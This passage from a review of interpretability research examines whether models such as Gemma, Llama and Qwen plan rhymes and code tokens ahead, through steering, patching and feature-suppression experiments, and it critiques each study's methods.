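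One feature in Gemma2 9B is consistent with this. It fires on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme. It doesn't fire on the line break after the second line, when the rhyme is no longer needed. Maar and colleagues steered at the first line break with the difference between this feature's decoder vector and that of a feature for "-eep" words. On one couplet, the model then produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fire at the line break, and steering that model there doesn't work either.

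Probing does not reveal this difference between models. In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui could predict the rhyme word better from the line break than from the next token, including in the Qwen and Llama models that don't use the line break. They suggest that the line break may attend to the word before it and encode its sound.

### Attention heads that carry the rhyme

In Gemma-3 27B, some part of the model must move information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by the share of their attention at the line break that went to the last word. The top three heads each gave it at least 95%.

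To test whether the top-ranked heads carry the rhyme information, they patched the model in two stages. In the first run, they replaced only the vector at the last word and recorded those heads' outputs at the line break. In the second run, they left the prompt unchanged and substituted only the recorded outputs. Any change in the rhyme must then come from information that travelled from the last word through those heads.

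Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the 63% from replacing the entire vector in the best layer. The 90% is a rough estimate, because its confidence interval extends beyond 100%. Random sets of heads had no effect. In a simpler version of the experiment, the top three heads by themselves did almost nothing, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 32% for fifteen heads, and Ma and Rui don't establish why.

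Maar and colleagues studied the next part of the route, from the first line into the second, in Gemma2 9B. One of their couplets begins:

"The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick
And stood for years, enduring"

The model normally continues with "every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it prefers "sun and rain". Let $L$ be the logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every". The researchers ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads the outputs they have under steering. The share of the steering effect that this restores is

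$$\frac{L_{patched} - L_{unsteered}}{L_{steered} - L_{unsteered}} = \frac{4.61 - (-2.60)}{5.48 - (-2.60)} = 89\%$$

For the other three couplets, the share was 59%, 66% and 93%.

This is the most direct evidence of backward planning in these studies, because the rhyme information changes "every" to "sun", two words before the rhyme. But the evidence comes from only four couplets, and the researchers chose positions where steering had a large effect. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually influence the output only near the end of that line, which resembles the late retrieval in Qwen-3.

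### Conflicting claims about Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their criteria for planning. The circuit for "habit" contained features for speech sounds and for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" mattered only when the model wrote the word. Nainani and colleagues therefore classify the couplet as improvisation, although this is a single prompt.

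In April 2026, Jacopin reported the apparent opposite in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, which presented itself as an independent confirmation of the Claude result. It studied the base version of Gemma 2 2B, along with Llama 3.2 1B. Base Gemma never rhymed when it saw just one line, so Jacopin used four-line poems that stop right before the last word. One ends:

"She wandered in the dark about,
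And found a hidden passage"

Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "out", inserted an "around" feature at one position at a time, and measured the probability that the next word would be "around". At nearly every position it stayed around 0.000005%. At the last token, "passage" or the space after it, it jumped to 45.7%. Jacopin repeated this with other words and transcoders:

| Model and number of transcoder features | Combinations of poem and inserted word | Effect largest at the last token | Inserted word reached a probability of 10% |
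|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 | 136 | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million | 264 | 62% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 | 47 | 85% | 9% |

The paper compares the first set of percentages with the 70% success rate in Claude, but the 70% is the share of new lines that ended with the inserted word. Jacopin's percentages are how often the effect was largest at the last token, however small it was. In most combinations for Gemma, the inserted word's probability stayed below one in a million.

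The position is a more serious problem. In Claude, the inserted feature acted from the line break, several words before the rhyme. In Jacopin's poems, the last token comes immediately before the rhyme, so there are no words in between for a plan to influence. A revised version from July 2026 acknowledges this and adds that later experiments found no causal effect at the line break in either model. It no longer claims to have replicated Claude's planning site.

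The jump at the last token would also occur if the features directly raised the probability of the word to be inserted. Jacopin had selected features whose decoder vectors point towards that word. Some of the most effective ones were in Gemma's last layer, after the final attention step. Information no longer moves between positions after that step, so these features could only have worked when inserted at the last token.

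Jacopin also names an attention head in layer 21 of Gemma as the main carrier of the decision. In the example, however, the "around" feature is in layer 22, so it cannot influence that head. The reported drop in the head's attention from 32% to 27% more likely comes from suppressing the "out" features, one of which is in layer 16.

With the position corrected, the two studies agree, because Jacopin's features work only at the final step, which Nainani and colleagues classify as improvisation.

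In Jacopin's tests on Gemma 2 2B, six other methods, including steering with average differences, failed to redirect the rhyme. Maar and colleagues made average differences work in every model they tried, but the results are hard to compare because the tests differed. Jacopin applied the steering just before the rhyming word and counted a success only if one particular word became the most likely output. Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right rhyme.

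### Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it?

Maar et al. and Hanna & Ameisen both tested for backward planning by removing the last word of the second line and letting the model fill it in again, but they got different results.

The regeneration test by Maar and colleagues leaves out the first line, so the model might be given only "And stood for years, enduring every". The score is how often it still produces a rhyme for "brick". Some rhyme families are common at the end of any sentence, so the researchers use the average rate for the other nine families as the chance level. All 23 models scored above it. When the researchers had steered the original line towards a new rhyme, the model regenerated that rhyme about as often as it regenerates its normal ones.

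The test shows that the remaining words favour the rhyme, but not how early they start to. "Enduring sun and" would favour "rain" even if the model had written "And stood for years" without planning a rhyme.

Meaning could also explain the effect. Many "-ight" words relate to light and darkness. If a first line ends in "night", the second may mention stars, which makes "light" a likely ending even without a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the rest of the first line stays the same, but the steering vector may contain some of that meaning. Ma and Rui's prompts can test this because their pairs, such as "grief" and "pain" or "dark" and "night", are close in meaning but differ in sound. If regeneration still favours the matching rhyme with such pairs, meaning can't explain much of the effect.

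Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line unchanged but suppressed its rhyme-sound features by multiplying them by −3, and multiplied features from a couplet with a different rhyme by 7. Qwen-3 8B and 14B then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair success since the 14B model normally rhymes only 60% of the time. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two largest models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling.

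They then tested whether the changed words help the model reach the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and let the model complete each one:

| Words before the rhyme | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| original | on | new rhyme about as often as with the steered words |
| steered | on | new rhyme about as often as with the original words |
| original | off | original rhyme almost 100% of the time |
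| steered | off | original rhyme about 60% of the time |

The first two rows count against backward planning, because the steered words gave the new rhyme no clear advantage. In the last two rows, the original words suit the original rhyme better, but this is only weak evidence for backward planning. The researchers had included only couplets that the model rhymed successfully, which almost guaranteed a rate near 100% for the original words.

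The presence of the first line may explain much of the disagreement. When the model can get the rhyme from the first line, it needs little help from the words in between. Suppose, using invented probabilities for the brick couplet, that without the first line the original words lead to an "-ain" rhyme 1% of the time and the steered words 30% of the time. If steering at the first line raises the probability for the original words to 92%, the same difference in logits between the two sets of words raises it to only a little over 99% for the steered ones. The regeneration test would record a large difference. Hanna and Ameisen's test would record none if the model always writes its most likely word, as in their other couplet experiments.

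This can't explain everything, because steering failed in more than half of Hanna and Ameisen's couplets. If the steered words had strongly favoured the new rhyme, the model should have written it in some of those couplets. The two results are compatible if the second line gives the rhyme only weak support. Anyone repeating the experiment should run both versions on the same couplets and report the probability of the new rhyme as well as the word the model wrote.

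### Planning a particular word

A representation of a sound can narrow the choice to words that rhyme, but it can't favor "rabbit" over "habit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light". They computed the steering vector from couplets that strongly suggested one of the two words, then applied it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the frequency of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that larger models may plan specific words more strongly, though this result comes from one prompt and two models.

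Hanna and Ameisen found word features in a small minority of Qwen-3 14B's couplets. The features became active shortly before the rhyme and often accompanied short set phrases. For instance, a "say 'night'" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night".

To test whether such features make a model prepare for their word, the researchers boosted them while models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even in Qwen-3 14B only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and visibly prepared for it. The preparation also spans only two or three words, far fewer than there are between the line break and "rabbit" in Claude.

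### Why models plan articles but seldom rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen propose that a model learns to plan only where planning reduces its training loss enough to justify the resources it uses. Choosing "an" because of "accountant" requires different mechanisms from choosing "like" because of "rabbit", so a model that learns one doesn't automatically learn the other. They therefore expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases.

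The difference in benefit could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million tokens of training text contain 5,000 places where knowing the noun helps the model choose the article, and that this reduces the loss by 0.5 each time, for a total of 2,500. If the same text contains 50 rhymed lines, each with six words before the rhyme, and knowing the rhyme word reduces the loss by 0.05 on each of those words, the total is 15. Knowing the rhyme word helps little in predicting each earlier word because many different openings can lead to the same rhyme.

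Capacity matters because a small model can reduce its loss more easily in other ways than by planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may learn to plan only once they have run out of these simpler improvements. This would explain why Qwen-3 14B plans ahead well when choosing between "a" and "an" but shows only traces of planning in verse.

Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, though, since Gemma2 9B uses it and Llama-3.1 70B doesn't. Jacopin suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters, because Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers, sustained a rhyme better than Llama 3.2 1B, with 16. But those two models also differ in training data and design, and depth isn't sufficient either, since Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers. Something else about the Gemma models may encourage them to use the line break, possibly their tokenizer, which separates a comma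 from the line break after it, while the Qwen and Llama tokenizers merge the two. However, the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokenizer and still don't use the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), propose teacher forcing as another reason. When a model trains on a poem, it is given the poet's own words leading up to the rhyme, so it can learn to write "rabbit" after "like a starving" without having to come up with the lead-up itself. When it writes its own poem, it may begin a line that no sensible rhyming word can finish.

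Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could encourage more planning, because the model has to continue from the openings it writes. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in base models. But the instruction-tuned models also rhymed more often, and planning scores rise with the rate of rhyming, so the difference may not reflect more planning. On the article task, base Qwen-3 models did slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones. A fairer test would compare the same model just before and after reinforcement learning, using only couplets that both versions rhyme.

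## Testing for planned words in code and ordinary prose

In the article task and the couplets, the experimenter knows roughly which word to look for, but in a program or a story, the model could be planning any of the words it has yet to write. Nainani and colleagues therefore let the model finish writing, then check whether it already represented a later token when it chose an earlier one.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, the model that improvised its rhyme for "grab it". The tasks came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a public collection of 974 short Python exercises, each with tests for checking whether a program is correct.

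### Searching for a word nobody has named

The search has five steps:

1. Choose one token of the finished program and find the circuit behind it. This is the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when all other features are set to zero.
2. Keep the features whose decoder vectors strongly promote some later token of the program. Group features in the same layer and position that promote the same later token.
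3. Suppress each group by subtracting its decoder vectors from the residual stream, at several strengths, and let the model write on. A group remains a candidate for planning if the next token changes, the text after it changes, the later token disappears and the output still makes sense.
4. Step back through the earlier positions where the group is active, to find the first one at which suppression still removes the later token.
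5. Test the remaining features at the moment when the model writes the later token. Those that matter only then count as improvisation.

Testing every feature separately would take far too long. Nainani and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt would need about 4.2 million tests, but their figures multiply to about 42 million, so the search avoids more tests than they claim.

| Stage | Number to test |
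|---|---|
| every feature in every layer and position (26 × 16,384 × 100) | about 42 million |
| features in the circuit | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| groups of about 50 features | at most 400 to 600 |

The second step also discards every feature that doesn't promote a later token, which should further reduce the number of groups. But each circuit explains only one token, so a full search has to repeat the process for every token of the program. The experiments took about 250 hours of GPU time, nearly all of it spent suppressing groups.

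Finding the circuit is cheap because it relies on an estimate of what each ablation would do. Let $a_0$ be a feature's activation and $m$ the probability of the chosen token. The estimated effect of ablating the feature is

$$-a_0 \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a \,=\, a_0(1 - k/10)}$$

The derivative measures how much the token's probability changes when the feature's activation changes slightly. The formula averages it over ten activation values between the original and zero. If a feature has an activation of 4 and the average derivative is 0.05, ablating it should lower the token's probability by about 0.2. The derivatives for all features can be calculated together.

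Starting from the next token's circuit excludes features like "Austin" at "Texas", which help only with a later word. This exclusion fits the definition of planning. But the 60% threshold means the circuit can omit a good part of the prediction, and that part might include a planning feature.

The search needs the finished text, so it can't detect a plan before the model carries it out. Nainani and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a version that could. At each step, it would list the active features that promote tokens not yet in the text and treat those tokens as candidates.

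### The comma before "key=lambda x: x[1]"

One exercise asks for a function that sorts a list of school subjects and marks by mark. Each entry is a pair, such as English and 88. Python normally sorts pairs by their first element, so the program has to specify the second. Python counts from zero, which makes the second element number 1. The instruction-tuned Gemma gets this right:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

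After "marks", a program that sorted by subject name could close the bracket, but one that sorts by mark needs a comma first. Nainani and colleagues found features that promote "1" in the circuit for this comma, eight tokens before the model writes "1". The earliest of these features was in the first layer, at the word "sorted", and "1" was the token it promoted most.

With these features suppressed, the model closed the bracket and ended the function. The resulting code is valid Python, but it sorts the subjects alphabetically and fails the tests. The researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

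The experiment shows that these features help produce the comma, but it is much less clear that they represent the coming "1". Once the model has closed the bracket, it no longer writes "key", "lambda" or "x" either, so a feature for any of them would have passed the same test. The feature at "sorted" might just represent that Python's sort function is often given a key.

An experimenter could check this by asking the model to sort by the third element, which requires "2" instead of "1". The comma is still necessary, so a feature for sorting with a key should work as before. A feature that represents the planned "1" should be inactive or have no effect.

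A further test would be to supply the comma by hand while the features are still suppressed, like supplying "an" before testing for "accountant". If the model still writes "key=lambda x: x[1]", the features influence the comma but not the "1", and there is no forward planning.

### A plan that starts too early

Another exercise asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model writes the correct formula:

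`(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`

According to Nainani and colleagues, the model is already planning the "2" when it writes the opening bracket. Suppressing features for "2" made it write the incorrect expression "tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1" instead.

They trace this plan back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt, in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But the feature at "find" can't be a plan for this formula, because a transformer can't use words that come later. The model's activations at "find" would be the same if the sentence went on to ask for the largest number in a list.

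The paper is also inconsistent about which token the suppressed features promote. The main text says "2", while the appendix says "1", which already appears in the prompt. If the appendix is right, the case should count as "can't say" under the paper's rule.

The search is less reliable for short tokens like these. Digits and brackets occur in nearly every program, so a feature that promotes digits in general will often match one that the model writes later. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though only one of their ten most-promoted tokens appeared later and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task. A long or unusual word is much less likely to match by chance.

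### Sorting digits to make the largest number

A better example is an exercise that asks for the largest number one can form from a list of digits. For 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 321. The model begins its program with `digits.sort()` and then joins the digits in reverse order.

Just before the model writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 promotes "sort". With that feature suppressed, the model wrote a different program, which begins with "max_num = 0" and searches the list for the largest single digit, returning 3 for 1, 2 and 3.

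This result is harder to dismiss. "Sort" doesn't appear in the prompt, and the model had processed the whole exercise by that point. The new program is also fluent and sensible, so suppressing the feature doesn't seem to have damaged the model in general. The feature might represent the idea of sorting rather than the word, but Hanna and Ameisen's definition covers planned concepts as well as planned words.

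Nainani and colleagues decline to classify one case from the same exercise. Later in the program, the model has written "max_" and is about to write "num". Some features there promote "-", which isn't in the prompt but which the model uses later in the line. Suppressing them made the model write "digits = len(digits)", followed by many lines of quotation marks. The minus sign disappeared along with nearly everything else the model would have written, so its absence is little evidence about planning.

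### How strong the suppression is

The researchers used a strength of 80 for both the minus sign and the "1" in the sorting exercise. This produced nonsense in one case and a clean closing bracket in the other, so a strength that works in one test can fail in another.

The strength multiplies every decoder vector in a group. For a group of 50 features with unit-length vectors, the total push is about 570 long if the vectors are at right angles to each other, and 4,000 if they all point the same way. Features that promote the same token probably overlap partly. Ordinary ablation would be a gentler test because it subtracts only as much of each vector as the feature contributed.

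Trying many groups at several strengths also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If each irrelevant group had a 1% chance of passing, at least one in a set of 100 would pass 63% of the time. A control with random features would show how often this happens, but Nainani and colleagues don't report one. Such a control should use groups of the same size, at the same positions and strengths, and count how many make some later token disappear while the text still makes sense.

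### How often Gemma plans in code

Nainani and colleagues ran the search on 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model solves:

| Verdict | Exercises | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| planning | 13 | 7 |
| improvisation | 11 | 11 |
| neither verdict | 36 | not reported |

The 13 planning cases are 22% of all the exercises but 54% of those with a verdict. If the model also planned in all 36 exercises without a verdict, the share would be 82%, so these figures don't show how common planning is. The model switched between planning and improvisation within a single program, sometimes from one token to the next, and the paper doesn't explain how several verdicts were combined into one for each exercise.

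The researchers found no rule for when the model plans. They excluded unclear cases from the comparison with the base model. The base model solved every improvisation exercise but only about half of the planning ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, the chance of all six being planning exercises would have been 1.3%.

The difference between planning and improvisation exercises is probably real, but planning may not be the cause. Exercises where the model seems to plan may be harder, for instance because they need longer expressions. Comparing planning and improvisation exercises that are equally difficult for another small model would help separate the effect of planning from that of difficulty.

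The failures are more informative. On the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had features for both "2" and "-", and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n−1). Suppressing the features for "-" made it write the correct formula. Damage to a model rarely improves its answer, so this is good evidence that those features contributed to the mistake.

On the largest-number exercise, the base model had features for "max" but none for sorting, and it failed the same way the tuned model did without its "sort" feature. Nainani and colleagues describe this as planning towards the wrong target. But the base model's program starts with "max", so a feature for "max" just before that word may only be predicting the next token.

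They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model can already do. This comparison is less certain because the autoencoders, which come from the public GemmaScope collection, were trained on the base model and may miss features that appeared only during tuning. Maar and colleagues found that steering changed the answers of instruction-tuned models more than those of base models on neutral questions, but saw no clear pattern on questions that strongly suggested an answer. These results also fit a modest effect of tuning, although a model that is easier to steer doesn't necessarily plan more.

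### Giving a model a word to write towards

In ordinary prose, many continuations are acceptable, and no test fails if the planned word never appears. So Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 a word to write, by boosting features from its couplets such as "say 'night'", and checked whether the model prepared for that word.

For each model, they took the ten words with the most features of this kind. They then set those features to three, five or seven times their original activations while the model continued fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories. The original activations presumably came from the couplets, since multiplying the activation of a feature that is inactive in a story would leave it at zero.

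The experiment used children's stories because the model probably has no strong plan of its own there. One of these stories is the example in which the girl "saw a cat in the night" instead of starting to follow it. Boosting "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". If the boost only made the model output the word as soon as possible, it could have written "a dream", so the adjectives look like preparation for the word.

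An output had to meet three conditions, which Hanna and Ameisen judged in different ways:

| Condition | How they judged it |
|---|---|
| The output contains the word | a program searched for it |
| The text is coherent up to the word | Claude Sonnet judged every output |
| The words before it prepare for it | the researchers read 100 examples per model |

On 100 outputs that the researchers also labelled, Claude agreed with them 80% of the time. Most of its mistakes were accepting incoherent texts. The researchers caught such texts when they read the examples for the third condition, and counted them as failures. Coherent texts that Claude wrongly rejected never reached that stage, so the final figure may be slightly too low. The researchers also asked Claude to judge the third condition, but found its answers unreliable.

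Larger models wrote the word and adapted its context more often, but their texts were no more coherent. The 14B model's rate of about 10% for all three conditions is an average over the three boost strengths, and strength made a large difference. When the boost was too strong, the models wrote the word where it didn't fit or wrote nothing else. Some features rarely produced their word.

The 10% is also a rough estimate because the researchers read few examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of outputs were coherent and contained the word, and that 25 of the 100 examples showed preparation. The estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%.

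The comparison between model sizes is also weak because each model was tested on its own ten words. "Own" nearly always follows a word like "her", so writing "her" before it would count as preparation even though this takes little planning. Many more words can come before "dream". If the larger models happened to have easier words, they would seem to plan better. Testing all the models on the words they have in common would remove this problem.

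The model may also write "in the night" without planning it. A strong boost could disturb the sentence enough to replace "and started" with "in the", and the model would then write "night" because the boost favours that word wherever a noun can come next. An experimenter could test this by stopping the story at "She saw a cat" and comparing the probability of "in" under equally strong boosts to "night" and "dream". If boosting "night" raises that probability clearly more, the feature is helping the model choose a word that leads up to "night".
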